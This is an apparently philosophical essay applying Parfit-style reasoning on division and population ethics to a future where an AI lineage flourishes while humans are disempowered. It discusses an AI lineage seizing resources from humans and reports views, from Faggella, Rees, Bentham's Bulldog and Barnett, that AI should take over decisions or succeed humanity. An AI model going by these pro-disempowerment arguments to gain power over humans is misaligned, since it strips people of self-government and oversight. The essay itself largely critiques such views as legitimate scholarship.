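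The perfectionist's position is harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. In *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) examines a view Parfit held late in his life, that many excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones, and that each additional life worth living adds value at an undiminished rate. Thomas compares a sure outcome of a great many mediocre lives with a gamble that almost certainly produces a tenth as many mediocre lives, but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the excellent ones. He argues that anyone who finds the gamble worse has to give up one of Parfit's two claims. A patient who preferred one excellent successor to any number of mediocre ones would face a similar choice. He could reject the gamble by supposing that each extra mediocre successor adds less value than the last.

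A reader's comment on Thornley's online essay *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* proposes giving the best-off branch full weight, the next a fraction *r*, the one after that *r*², and so on. If *r* is one half, the branches together can't be worth more than twice the best one, however many there are, so branches at welfare level 1 can never outweigh a branch at level 100.

This rule satisfies both of Gustafsson and Kosonen's principles and provides nearly everything the prudential reading requires. With *r* at one half and the AI branch at 100, restoring human power raises the total from 115 to 130, a gain of 15. With the AI branch at 10, the human branch is the better one, and the gain is 30. The human branch counts for less only when the AI branch is doing better. Unlike averaging, the rule never implies that she would be better off without the humans.

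According to the same comment, preferring many modest branches is like preferring an extremely long life that is barely worth living at each moment to a shorter, wonderful one. People who think the long life could be better if it lasted long enough have less reason to find the Prudential Repugnant Conclusion troubling, and so less reason to adopt fading weights.

Even for people who do find the conclusion troubling, it is weak evidence about a choice that involves only two branches. A rule could give full weight to the first ten branches and less and less weight to later ones. That rule would still prevent huge numbers of mediocre branches from outweighing an excellent one, but under it a flourishing AI branch would not reduce the value of the human one.

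With fading weights, the result also depends heavily on how one counts branches. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that digital people could split easily, and their copies could split again. Suppose that the AI lineage consists of 10,000 systems, each at 100, and that each counts as a separate branch. The human branch would then rank 10,001st, with a weight so small that restoring human power would be worth practically nothing. Under the square root of the sum, the gain would fall from 1.25 to 0.015. Counting each human as a branch would change the figures again.

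We can count the people who leave the hospital after My Division, but there is no comparable fact about how many branches a lineage contains. It would be odd if someone's reason to care about human self-government depended on whether she counted the AI systems as one civilization or as 10,000 individuals. Under the rules that add a separate value for each branch, the restoration is worth the same however she counts them.

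### If the connection is weaker

These examples assume that the person alive before the division is fully connected to both branches. According to Thomas, someone with only a two-thirds stake in a later person's welfare should be indifferent between three units of benefit for that person and two units for himself now.

For the two lineages, this means multiplying each branch's level by her stake in it before combining them. When the combination is an average, the stakes become the odds of the lottery, so a full stake in the human branch and a half stake in the AI branch give odds of two to one. The table gives the value of restoring human power when her stake in the human branch is full and the AI branch is at 100.

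| Her stake in the AI branch | Sum | Average | Square root of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | 15 | 1.25 |
| Half | 30 | 20 | 1.54 |
| None | 30 | 30 | 2.27 |

If AI successors have less to do with humanity, their success reduces the value of the human branch by less, under any rule where it reduces that value at all. A weaker stake in the human branch, by contrast, lowers the value of the restoration under the sum too, to 15 if the stake is only half. A long overlap would tend to weaken both stakes.

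Thomas reports that many people have the intuition that a man who divides has only half a stake in each of the resulting people, even if he is fully connected to both. This would bring back averaging. The intuition is natural if stakes are like probabilities, and Thomas considers treating the degree of connection between two people at different times as the probability that they are the same person. The chance that the man is Lefty and the chance that he is Righty could not then both be greater than one half, because otherwise there would be some chance that Lefty is Righty, and there is none.

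But reasons for concern, unlike the chances in a lottery, don't have to add up to one. If the patient has a full stake in Lefty when the other transplant fails, and only half a stake when it succeeds, then his stake in Lefty depends on whether Righty exists, which contradicts the intrinsicness premise. Thomas finds such cases hard to judge and draws no firm conclusion about the size of the stakes.

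Degrees of connection also lead to another version of the Prudential Repugnant Conclusion, which Gustafsson and Kosonen trace to the philosopher Nils Holtug. In this version, the many successors have excellent lives rather than poor ones, but hardly any connection to the original. Suppose there are 10,000 flourishing AI systems at 100, and her stake in each is one thousandth. By the sum, they are worth 1,000 to her, ten times as much as a single successor at 100 to whom she is fully connected. A large enough number of near strangers would then do more for her self-interest than someone who carried on her whole mental life. The good of so many strangers seems to fit more naturally under the outcome reading, which requires no connection.

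### Single Torture and Double Torture

In the examples so far, both branches have good lives. The philosopher Jacob Ross uses much darker examples to argue that division undermines ordinary ideas about self-interest, whatever happens to identity. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) describes several of these examples and defends Lewis's theory, in which two people share a body before the operation, against Ross's argument.

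In Single Torture, a man who has experienced nothing but torture has an operation that preserves the left half of his brain and replaces the right half with a duplicate. His captors then torture him for ten more years. In Double Torture, the operation divides him into Lefty and Righty, and the captors torture Lefty for ten years and Righty for nine. Nobody thinks that the man has an important reason to prefer Double Torture, which adds nine years of torture to the ten. Yet if we average the two branches, Double Torture comes out better, because the average of ten and nine years is only 9.5.

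Ross argues that Lewis's theory leads to a similar mistake if a coin toss decides which of the two men gets the shorter sentence. Before the operation, each of them has an even chance of nine or ten years, so each can expect 9.5 years. If the man doesn't divide, he can expect ten. If people care fundamentally about their own futures, the theory seems to give him a reason to choose division.

Noonan replies that neither man can have this expectation. Since they still share every thought, neither can wonder whether he will be the one who gets ten years. Each can think only, "One of us will get ten years and the other nine." They don't know whether the man with the left half of the brain will get the longer sentence, but that isn't the same as either man not knowing what will happen to him. So neither has a self-interested reason to choose division.

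After the operation, each man can consider only himself. Suppose Lefty gets nine years of torture but would have had ten without the division. Ross finds it counterintuitive that Lefty would have an important reason to prefer the division, since it added nine years of torture to the world. Noonan sees nothing odd in this, because nine years are better for Lefty than ten, even though God might not count the shorter sentence in favour of the division.

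This is a good defence of Lewis's theory against these examples, but the theory has problems elsewhere. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan, 2015), six people are about to share a pie when one says that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. If Lewis is right, a hundred people are already sitting in her chair, and each will enjoy whatever she eats. A sixth of the pie gives anyone who eats it 32 units of enjoyment, and the whole pie gives 63. If she gets the whole pie, the other five would lose 160 units between them and the hundred people in her chair would gain 3,100. Anyone who wants to maximize well-being, counted person by person, should then give her the whole pie.

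Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, finds a related problem. If a man is suffering in front of you, then on Lewis's theory the number of sufferers, one or two, depends on whether surgeons divide him many years from now. Kowalczyk thinks it implausible that this could affect how bad the man's suffering is today. Like Ross, he concludes that changing the metaphysics of division does not remove the ethical problem.

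### When the branches compete

Noonan explicitly sets aside Ross's case against Parfit's view that identity is not what matters. In *Divided we fall*, Ross (2014) describes a sequence of divisions in which, as Gustafsson and Kosonen report, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, given hard-to-reject assumptions about how the fortunes of branches combine. *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest* argues for the more radical view that people cannot rationally give any special weight to their own interests, using cases in which identity seems to break down.

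Gustafsson and Kosonen hold that once Lefty and Righty exist, neither is connected to the other's future by the relation that matters. The two can therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both act selfishly than if neither does. Gustafsson and Kosonen do not think the sequential case refutes any particular rule for combining branches.

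The same could happen to two lineages. Suppose the human branch starts at 60 and the AI branch at 100, and each can seize resources from the other. A branch that does so gains 10 and the other loses 20, because the struggle destroys some of the resources.

| | The AI lineage holds back | The AI lineage seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | Humans 60, AI 100 | Humans 40, AI 110 |
| **Humans seize** | Humans 70, AI 80 | Humans 50, AI 90 |

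Each lineage does better by seizing, whatever the other does. If both seize, they end up at 50 and 90 instead of 60 and 100. Someone alive before the division, with a stake in both, also loses. The sum of the two branches falls from 160 to 140, and the average, the maximum and both square-root rules give her less too. Choosing a different one of these rules wouldn't prevent this, because the lineages are not acting on her interests. That supports Gustafsson and Kosonen's response to Ross. Ordinary people can also get into a Prisoner's Dilemma, and few conclude that they have no reason to look after themselves.

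The dilemma would disappear if each lineage had a large enough stake in the other. A lineage that cared about the other's losses more than half as much as its own would see that seizing does more harm than good by its own measure. Interbranch survival, as described in *Fission, sameness, and survival*, might provide such a stake if relation R holds across branches and is enough to justify concern. Thomas is also not certain that Lefty has no stake in Righty's welfare, because the two are so unusually related. But both suggestions are about people who come from a single mind. Two lineages would be more likely to hold back out of affection or fair-mindedness, or because they expected retaliation.

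Humans who have lost their power can hardly retaliate and cannot seize anything, so the AI lineage can take what it wants, leaving them at 40 while it rises to 110. For someone alive before the division, this is worse than mutual restraint under the sum, which falls from 160 to 150, and under both square-root rules. Under fading weights with *r* at one half, she would be indifferent, because the total is 130 either way.

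If she isn't indifferent, she has a reason to bind both lineages before they separate. Someone about to divide could put his money into a trust that neither Lefty nor Righty could withdraw from at will. Similarly, people who expect a civilization to divide could try to give humans legal rights and a share of resources that the AI lineage could not later take away. They would have to do this while humans still had enough power to enforce the arrangement.

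## What a successor can and cannot make good

Anyone who tries to protect the human branch in advance judges the future by what they care about. On the outcome reading, we set aside their point of view and judge the future as a whole. A flourishing AI lineage makes that future better, but it offsets the human loss only if it reduces some part of that loss.

In a divided civilization, humans can lose two kinds of goods. Shared goods have a value that does not depend on which lineage has them, while lineage-bound goods consist in how the lives of the people in one lineage go. Suppose, by analogy, that a flood destroys one of a town's two libraries, and both held the same books. The town has lost a building, but people can still read everything they could read before. If the flood also drowns a librarian, the good health of the librarian across town does not make his death a smaller loss.

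### Knowledge, art and unfinished work

A mathematical proof is a shared good. If it matters only that somebody finds out whether a conjecture is true, an AI system can do this as well as a human can.

Much of the writing on such goods is about extinction. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) contrasts two accounts of why extinction would be bad. On equivalence views, it would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involved, while on further-loss views it would also be bad because of what would be missing afterwards. One such loss is unfinished business, such as the search for a complete scientific theory of the universe.

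An AI lineage could finish that theory, but some of what humanity leaves unfinished is about humans in particular. Torres quotes I. F. Clarke, who in 1971 counted world peace and universal prosperity among humanity's unfinished aims. Peace among AI systems would not end a war between two human countries.

A successor could make good part of the loss of art. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, which Torres discusses, the survivor of a plague mourns the loss of painting, music, theatre and laughter. Successors could look after the paintings and put on new plays. They might laugh too, but people who value laughter mostly want to go on laughing with their friends, and an AI system's amusement doesn't give them that.

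Humans who lost power would still have most of their knowledge and art, so a successor would have little of it to make good. In both case B, where no successor flourishes, and case C, where successors do, humans keep their libraries and museums, skills such as playing the cello, and plenty of time to write. The main exceptions are projects that need public money or political support, such as a space telescope, which people without influence might be unable to get built. Successors who built the telescope and shared the pictures would make good that part of the loss.

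### Could AI successors be the people who come after us?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the value of much of what we do depends on other people living after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their lives normally, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many of them would lose interest in much of what they now care about. A researcher working on a cancer treatment that will take decades to develop might see no point in continuing.

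Part of this reaction could be horror at the deaths of children and friends. Scheffler therefore adds a case in which everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but no new people are born, and he expects people to feel a similar gloom. In Torres's summary of his conclusion, knowing that extinction was imminent would leave many of us despondent and detached from much that gives our lives value.

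Whether AI successors could take the place of future people depends on what an activity needs those people for. A mathematician needs colleagues who will use her theorem, and AI systems could do that. A cancer researcher needs patients, which AI systems could not be because they do not get cancer. A poet needs readers who can be moved by a poem about a father's funeral. An AI lineage strongly connected to humanity might include such readers, but one that had kept our physics without any memory of our families probably would not.

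Scheffler, as quoted by Torres, also holds that valuing something usually involves "wanting it to be sustained and to persist over time". His examples of what would disappear with humanity include singing, friendship and family celebrations. If successors had friendships of their own, friendship would survive. That would be some comfort to a person who cares about friendship in general, but less to one who cares about her grandchildren having friends.

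If humans survive, Scheffler's disaster doesn't happen in case B or case C, because people will live after us whether or not the machines flourish. The cancer researcher still has future patients, but she may lose interest in her work because AI systems will find the treatment whether or not she goes to the laboratory. This loss of purpose comes from no longer being needed, and flourishing successors don't remedy it. It might be harder to bear if they did her job better and enjoyed it more.

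### A second carrier

Even if humans keep their books and science, they could still die out later, and a second lineage would then preserve whatever it shared with them. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) illustrates this with a warehouse that holds the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. Shredding 999 does not destroy the play, but shredding the last one does. He uses the example to argue that switching off identical copies of an AI system is a small loss as long as one remains. The same reasoning applies to any good that both lineages carry.

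Suppose the shared inheritance of knowledge and art is worth 100, and each lineage independently has a 10 percent chance of dying out over some period.

| Who carries the inheritance | Chance of losing it | Expected loss | Expected loss if humans were certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Humans and AI successors | 1% | 1 | 0 |

Making human survival certain would save an expected 10 units of the shared inheritance if humans were its only carriers, but only 1 if a successor lineage also carried it. A successor therefore does reduce how much human survival matters for preserving that inheritance.

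The size of the offset depends on how much the successors have inherited. If they carry only half of the inheritance by value, the other half has no backup, and making human survival certain would save 5.5. The offset also depends on whether the same disaster could destroy both lineages. If half of the risk to humans comes from disasters that would also destroy the successors, the chance of losing the whole inheritance is at least 5 percent, however safe the successors are otherwise. The AI lineage is also questionable as insurance if it is itself the main danger to humans.

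Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose a successor as this kind of backup. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, a successor might preserve that value and pass it on.

A successor could reduce the loss that Parfit thought was the worst part of human extinction. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1 percent would also destroy everything humanity might have gone on to do. If successors could do some of those things, the second war would be less bad than he thought, though it would kill just as many people.

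Broad definitions of humanity, such as Ord's, can obscure human deaths. If AI successors who counted as part of humanity killed every member of our species, humanity would technically not have gone extinct. Torres says this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the killing of everyone, but more than eight billion people would still have died.

Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view, on which successors make extinction less bad only if they reduce the suffering and early death involved. They might reduce the suffering a little. People who knew that everything was ending could feel a despair that ordinary disasters do not cause, because nobody could tell them that life would go on. Knowing that their successors would remember them might help. The philosopher Günther Anders, whom Torres also discusses, feared that extinction would inflict a "second death" on people who had already died,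 by removing everyone who could remember them. Successors who kept the archives and cared about their contents could prevent this.

In the scenario, however, humans are alive. They still have *Hamlet*, and they still remember their dead. Disempowerment alone does not destroy their copy of human culture, so the successor's having another copy makes disempowerment less bad only indirectly. If people without influence are more likely to die out eventually, as some accounts of gradual disempowerment warn, a second copy reduces how much could be lost if they did.

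### The people in the human lineage

The second-carrier argument works because a play is the same play wherever someone performs it, but a life isn't like that. Ten billion AI systems living without pain would not ease a man's arthritis. If they developed a drug and gave it to him, he would benefit from their help, not from how well their own lives were going.

Hendrycks's formula for concern shows what can go wrong when we extend the reasoning about copies to people. Hendrycks proposes that an agent should multiply each entity's wellbeing by its connectedness to the agent, and add up the results. Connectedness here means how much of the agent's pattern of memories, values and relationships the entity carries. In one version, entities that carry the same piece of the pattern split the credit for it:

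connectedness of an entity = sum, over the pieces it carries, of (the piece's share of the whole pattern ÷ the number of entities that carry it)

Suppose the pattern is today's civilization, with ten equally important pieces, and each lineage counts as a single entity. If humans alone carry all ten pieces, their connectedness is 1. If an AI lineage also comes to carry eight of them, human connectedness falls to 2/10 + 8/20 = 0.6. Restoring human power, which raised human wellbeing by 30 in the earlier example, would then be worth only 18.

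This seems right for the preservation of *Hamlet* but wrong for the relief of arthritis. It would be absurd to care less about a woman's pain because machines had read the same books as she had. The reduction also does not depend on whether the AI lineage flourishes, since it would be just as large if the successors' lives were barely good. Hendrycks says splitting the credit is not essential to the theory and there may be better measures of connectedness. The formula also measures value from the point of view of a particular person or community, so it does not directly support the outcome reading.

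Hendrycks uses the same splitting of credit to argue against replacing humanity. Trillions of similar AI systems would share little of our history, and each would get only a tiny fraction of the credit for whatever they did share. Hendrycks would rather have new minds join human society gradually, through particular roles and lasting relationships. That would bring more good lives into the world without making anyone already there dispensable.

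Security is more complicated than welfare, because the success of the AI lineage could make humans either safer or less safe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, predicts that humans might live very well after permanently losing control. Farmed animals suffer because people get something out of them, but advanced AI systems would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them. Looking after humans would also use almost none of their resources. A little goodwill might therefore be enough, just as people would probably spare a civilization of intelligent octopuses if doing so were easy and safe.

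On this account, a richer AI lineage could more easily be kind to humans, but it would also be harder to resist if it stopped. A reader commenting on the essay calls the balance very fragile, arguing that humans would die out if the systems valued them slightly less and would be given some power if the systems valued them slightly more. The lineage's wealth may make mistreatment less likely, but humans would be no more secure unless they had rights they could enforce.

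Self-government is the human loss that an AI lineage's success can least make up for. When Norway became independent of Sweden in 1905, Finland was still under Russian rule, and Norway's independence did not give the Finns any more control over their own government. Likewise, if AI systems govern themselves wisely, that is good for them, but disempowered humans still have no say in how they live.

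Self-government might matter only as a means to good decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) finds this plausible and argues that wise AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. We already hand many decisions to elected representatives, and few people object that children cannot vote. If AI systems made better decisions than humans, they could serve the purpose that human self-government served.

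Neither comparison quite fits the scenario. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up, but humans in the scenario can't dismiss the AI systems or outgrow their rule, however old or well informed they become. Even if self-government is only a means, AI systems could replace it only by governing humans well, and they could flourish among themselves without doing that.

### The novelist and the philosopher

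If success cannot be transferred from one lineage to the other, the two might still divide the work in a way that suits both. Parfit thought that a person about to divide could do this. People can ordinarily intend only their own actions, so Parfit introduces quasi-intentions, which can be about what a different person will do. In his example, someone quasi-intends that one of the people resulting from a division will roam the world and that the other will stay at home. Both would wake up with these quasi-intentions and would carry them out unless they changed their minds.

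Quasi-intentions could resolve conflicts between ambitions. Parfit supposes that he strongly wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher, and that each career would take a lifetime. If he divided, one resulting person could write novels and the other philosophy, and each would be glad if the other did well.

A critic might object that Parfit wanted to be a successful novelist himself, so if he is neither of the resulting people, nobody has fulfilled his ambition. Parfit replies that there is no deep fact about whether he will be one of them, so whether his ambition is fulfilled cannot depend on what we call them. The objection is stronger for civilizations. If an AI probe finds life around another star, that can satisfy an astronomer who wants to know whether there is any, but it cannot satisfy someone who wants humans to walk on a planet there, whatever we call the probe.

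Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Parfit also imagines being torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire. He could quasi-intend for one of the resulting people to do the duty and the other to do what he desires. But the one assigned the duty would feel the same desire, and would ask why he should be the one to give it up. If the desire were to elope with someone who wanted only one companion, the two would have to compete, and the loser might grudgingly do the duty.

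Suppose humans stay at home while their successors explore the universe. Under a compromise suggested by Bentham's Bulldog, this would be more like the case of the novelist and the philosopher than that of the eloper and the man left with the duty. Humans would have complete control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems would decide how to use the rest of the cosmos. Most people care mainly about what happens near the Earth, and distant galaxies would take a very long time to reach, so humans would be giving up something few of them want.

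*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a similar division as an enormous loss. It estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach, and that humans would get only a tiny fraction of them. The size of that share would limit how far the minds living there could grow, and eventually how long they could last, however well AI systems managed it. Once the stars have burned out and resources are running low, the limited share might force people to live shorter lives or have a smaller civilization.

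These assessments differ partly because they concern people who want different things. A retired teacher in Leeds would not notice any loss if machines settled another galaxy. But her remote descendants might want to grow into minds as powerful as the strongest AI systems, and someone would already have given away what they needed. Unlike Lefty, who can remember agreeing to be the philosopher, those descendants never agreed to stay at home.

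A fairer division would therefore leave the roles open. Humans who wanted to travel could, and future generations could claim a larger share. It would also help if the people dividing the roles had to accept either one without knowing which would be theirs. Someone happy to write either novels or philosophy could accept an equal chance of each. Few people would accept an equal chance of running the universe or living in a small part of it for ever, unless the small part was very comfortable and they had no great ambitions.

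The scenario is also worse for humans than this compromise, because they do not control even the solar system. AI systems do the exploring and decide how to run things at home, while humans are left with a comfortable life.

A broad enough definition of humanity can hide this loss too. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* would count even very alien AI systems as part of humanity's future if people within that future, after reflection, endorsed them as a good part of it. Humanity would then not have lost the galaxies. But the humans at home would still have the same share, and if the endorsement had to come from them, they might reasonably ask for a larger share first.

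### If the successor is worth more than we are

Daniel Faggella, who founded the research company Emerj, argues that we should aim to create a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him as saying that it would have "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. The idea has enough of a following to have its own invitation-only symposium. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

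If a worthy successor appears and humans survive beside it, the future could be a great success by Faggella's standard whatever happens to the humans. But the value the successor adds would not make the humans' loss any smaller, and its greater value would not give it a reason to take power from them if both could flourish. If the successor can let people run their own towns while giving up almost nothing, a future in which they do so is better by any standard that gives human lives some weight.

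The word "subsequently" also seems to imply that moral value follows from capability and survival. That is doubtful, since kings are not worth more than their subjects, and a virus that outlived us would not be worth more than we are. A highly capable system might have a better life than any human, but this would depend on what its life was like.

Critics of such views call them successionism and distinguish two versions. One holds that humans should no longer steer the future, and the other that humans need not be among those whose experiences make the future good. The critics compare the successionist to a salesman who offers to replace a forest with plastic trees that are greener and full of mechanical birds. When a forest lover names something she likes about real trees, the salesman promises more of that too. She is right to refuse, because she values this forest, and no list of its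 qualities would capture everything she values in it.

A forest can improve, and comparing successors to plastic trees is unfair to the better kinds, such as a conscious AI system that loved music. But the critics are right that it is risky to treat every human good as a quantity that something else could have more of. If we replaced people with beings that scored higher on our list of goods, we might discover too late, or never, that we had left something off it.

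When humans survive, the original forest is still standing, and the argument has much less force against the second version of successionism because humans are still having experiences. Against the first version, the critics argue instead that people have a right to help shape their own future without first proving that they would do it best. This treats self-government as a lineage-bound good. The same principle might also give AI systems a right to shape their future, which would support sharing power between the lineages but not leaving either with none.

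### If the successors have no experiences

The *Martin Rees* episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Rees, a cosmologist, regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. The condition in the title matters because, if the successors have no experiences, then on most accounts of wellbeing nobody's life goes better when humans step aside.

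The future would then be a version of case B, though it might still be good. Machines that felt nothing could prove theorems, restore paintings and find cures, and living humans could understand the theorems, look at the paintings and take the medicine. A mathematician who wanted her conjecture settled might not mind whether the system that settled it felt any satisfaction. But the poet who hoped to move future readers could move only the human ones.

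The value of a second carrier would depend on someone eventually benefiting from it. If humans died out, unconscious machines could keep every copy of *Hamlet* in perfect condition, with nobody to see the play. A few people might still think this worthwhile. Torres mentions the view that great works of art are valuable for their own sake. If that is right, a painting could be worth preserving even with no one to see it, though this is harder to believe of a joke.

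Such machines could also preserve the means to bring humanity back, as a seed bank does for plants. The discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers an AI system that lets living humans die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Even an unconscious successor could therefore reduce the stakes of extinction by making it reversible. But the people it let die would still have lost their lives, and the stored data would be worth very little if it were never used to restart humanity.

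Hendrycks counts only entities that have wellbeing, and leaves open what wellbeing is. Successors without experiences would add no wellbeing if it consists of pleasure, but they might add a great deal if achieving goals is enough. Someone who accepts the second theory could still claim that the AI lineage is flourishing, though most people would probably question whether it can flourish if none of its members experience anything.

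If the AI lineage has no experiences, it can still be useful to humans and keep things safe for later people. But anything it makes or preserves could do good only through the lives of humans, animals or later conscious beings. As long as only humans could enjoy the novels and discoveries, it would matter more, not less, whether they had a say in what the machines were doing.

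## Whether gains to one lineage can justify losses to the other

Suppose the successors do have experiences, and billions of them lead wonderful lives. On the moral-weight reading, a toothache would then be a slightly weaker reason to call a dentist in case C than in case B.

Few people would defend the claim that the successors' gains make human losses matter less, but many more would defend the claim that those gains can outweigh the losses. A council that demolishes a house to build a hospital may give the owner's interests full weight and still decide that the patients' interests are greater. It would be odd to say that losing her home matters less to the owner, or should matter less to the council, because the patients recovered.

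Even if gains in some lives can justify losses in others, they can do so only when the gains required the losses. The patients' recovery can justify the demolition only if the hospital could not have been built somewhere else. So we would still need to know whether the successors' gains depended on the human losses.

### The separateness of persons

People often accept a loss for a later gain in their own lives, such as an hour in the dentist's chair for years without toothache. Utilitarians, who think we should produce the greatest total of benefits minus burdens, reason the same way across different people's lives. Their critics object that this overlooks the separateness of persons, which means that each person has their own life to lead. The dental patient who endures the drilling also gets the relief. If a dentist could spare a stranger years of toothache by drilling the patient's healthy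 teeth, the patient would have the pain and get nothing for it.

The philosopher John Rawls rejected any reasoning that balances one person's gains against another's losses. Ralph Barton Perry, an earlier American philosopher, wrote that the happiness of a million people does nothing to make up for the torture of one.

The objection applies just as well to humans and AI systems, which are different beings even if they share a history and a literature.

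Parfit makes one exception for benefits to people we love, which can compensate us. A father who works nights to pay for his daughter's training may feel fully compensated when she qualifies. Someone who loved the AI successors in that way might feel compensated by their success, but her love would not compensate a neighbour who didn't share it.

### Less deep boundaries

The best answer to the objection is in chapter 15 of *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit separates two claims that critics of utilitarianism tend to treat as one. The Claim about Compensation is that benefits to one person cannot compensate a stranger for a burden. The Objection to Balancing is that such benefits cannot morally outweigh the burden, however large they are. Parfit accepts the first claim but denies that the second follows from it. For example, a nurse with a single dose of a drug might rightly give it to the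 patient it would help more, even though the other patient gets no compensation.

He then appeals to reductionism, which he thinks makes the unity of a life less deep than most people assume. Two people are separate just in that they are not the same person, so if being the same person is a less deep fact, being separate people must be too. The boundaries between lives would then be less like the lines between squares on a chessboard and more like the borders between countries.

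Reductionism about personal identity has two opposing effects on principles of fair distribution. Parfit imagines that we could impose a hardship on a child, either for the child's own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to a younger brother. Most people find the hardship easier to justify if the child will benefit. A reductionist may see less difference, because a small child is only weakly connected to the adult it will become. Perhaps it is unfair to burden the child even for the sake of that adult, in which case fairness applies within lives as well as between them. But a reductionist may also give fairness less weight, because the boundaries between lives are less deep. If fairness has no weight, it no longer matters where it applies, and the result is utilitarianism.

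Rawls and the philosopher David Gauthier suggested that utilitarians were treating humankind as if it were one enormous person. On Parfit's account, utilitarians can instead regard each person as less unified than we thought. A utilitarian could therefore weigh AI gains against human losses without pretending that the two lineages formed a single organism.

Parfit supports the argument by imagining a choice between helping two nations. We could relieve more suffering in one, but that nation was happier in earlier centuries. Most people would help where they could do the most good, and would not try to even out the suffering in the two nations' histories. If lives are like the histories of nations, perhaps we should not try to even out suffering between lives either.

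He concludes that giving fairness little or no weight is more plausible than it would be if personal identity involved a further fact. He adds that giving it no weight may still be implausible, and he does not claim to have proved utilitarianism.

### Adams's criticism

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, the philosopher Robert Adams (1989) rejects the step from reductionism to a more impersonal morality. He says hardly anyone infers the importance of their own life from a theory of what persons are. People care about whole lives because so much of what they do depends on that concern, such as raising children with their adult lives in mind, marrying, and taking out thirty-year mortgages. He cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who reported that Parfit had convinced her of reductionism but that she was no less interested in persons.

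Adams also attacks a more radical argument from the same chapter. Suppose a man has enjoyed more than his fair share of luxury and then divides. Someone proposes to give Lefty and Righty less than their fair share because they have already had their luxury. If personal identity is a further fact and the man was really Righty, Lefty can protest that he never had any luxury, even if he remembers it well. This may suggest that only the further fact makes compensation over time possible, so if there is no such fact, nothing people enjoyed earlier can compensate them for a burden now. Parfit considers both this conclusion and its denial defensible.

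Adams replies that this does not follow. In ordinary life, the person who had the luxury is the same person who now goes short, whatever makes them the same. The example shows at most that compensation requires identity, not that the identity has to be deep.

Humans in a divided civilization could use Lefty's protest. Someone might say that humanity has run the world for thousands of years, so it has had its turn and can't complain if others run it now. A woman born after the division could reply that she never had a turn. Her case is stronger than Lefty's, because he at least remembers the luxury and is continuous with the man who enjoyed it.

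Adams's most useful point for a divided civilization is that almost everyone is a reductionist about nations, yet most people still think a nation can be guilty and can be owed compensation. After the First World War, Germany could not have settled its debt to Belgium by paying France, even if Belgium was nothing over and above its people and their institutions. If reductionism about nations doesn't undermine such claims, reductionism about persons may not either.

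Tännsjö, in *Morality and Personal Identity*, questions whether reductionism makes identity less deep. A fact can consist in more basic facts and still mark an important distinction. Chemists reduced water to H₂O, but nobody concluded that this made the difference between water and other liquids superficial.

None of this shows that Parfit was unreasonable to care less about the boundaries between lives. Adams accepts that someone could hold this as a deep conviction, and compares it to a religious one. But such a conviction is a better basis for being generous oneself than for imposing losses on people who don't share it. Someone who no longer sees her life as very separate from others' may give away her own house, but she shouldn't give away her neighbour's.

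### From two persons to two lineages

If the reply works, it works for any two people, such as a baker in Lima and a fisherman in Oslo. It does not depend on fission, shared ancestors, or how much human culture the successors inherit. It therefore gives no special support to the idea that a lineage's success can justify losses to the lineage it came from.

The reply also applies in both directions. If less deep boundaries allow large gains for AI systems to outweigh human losses, they equally allow large gains for humans to outweigh losses to AI systems. The principle that benefits and burdens should be fairly shared loses weight, but a human's pain counts exactly as much as before, because utilitarians count every equal benefit or burden equally. So even if the reply succeeded completely, it would not establish the moral-weight reading.

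The philosopher Thomas Nagel made an objection that is particularly strong when two lineages exist side by side. He argued that concern for equality requires only a distinction between different people's experiences at the same time. He thought a theory of identity over time determines the size of the units we should treat fairly, such as whole lives or shorter stretches of life, but doesn't make fairness less important. Parfit replied that a change in our view of the facts can affect how much weight a principle has as well as what it applies to, and that Nagel had not shown otherwise.

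Even if Parfit is right about weight, different minds are still distinct at any given time. He illustrates compensation at a single moment with a climber whose face is freezing in the wind but who has a sublime view. The view compensates the climber because one person has both experiences. If the climber saw only fog while an AI system enjoyed the view through a camera, the AI's enjoyment would not compensate the climber for the cold.

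### Barnett and the aristocracy

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, defends peaceful disempowerment without relying on any theory of persons. In a January 2025 comment on an announcement of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he argued that such disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view.

Barnett compares humans to the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, whose class lost influence as the economy grew. Few people now regret this. Growth can benefit everyone at once, so individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off as their class declined, and industry made most of the non-aristocratic majority better off. He argues that humans and AI systems with different goals could likewise both gain from trade. AI systems may also have interests that deserve respect. He thinks we should welcome AI systems pursuing their own aims peacefully and lawfully,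 as we do when children grow up.

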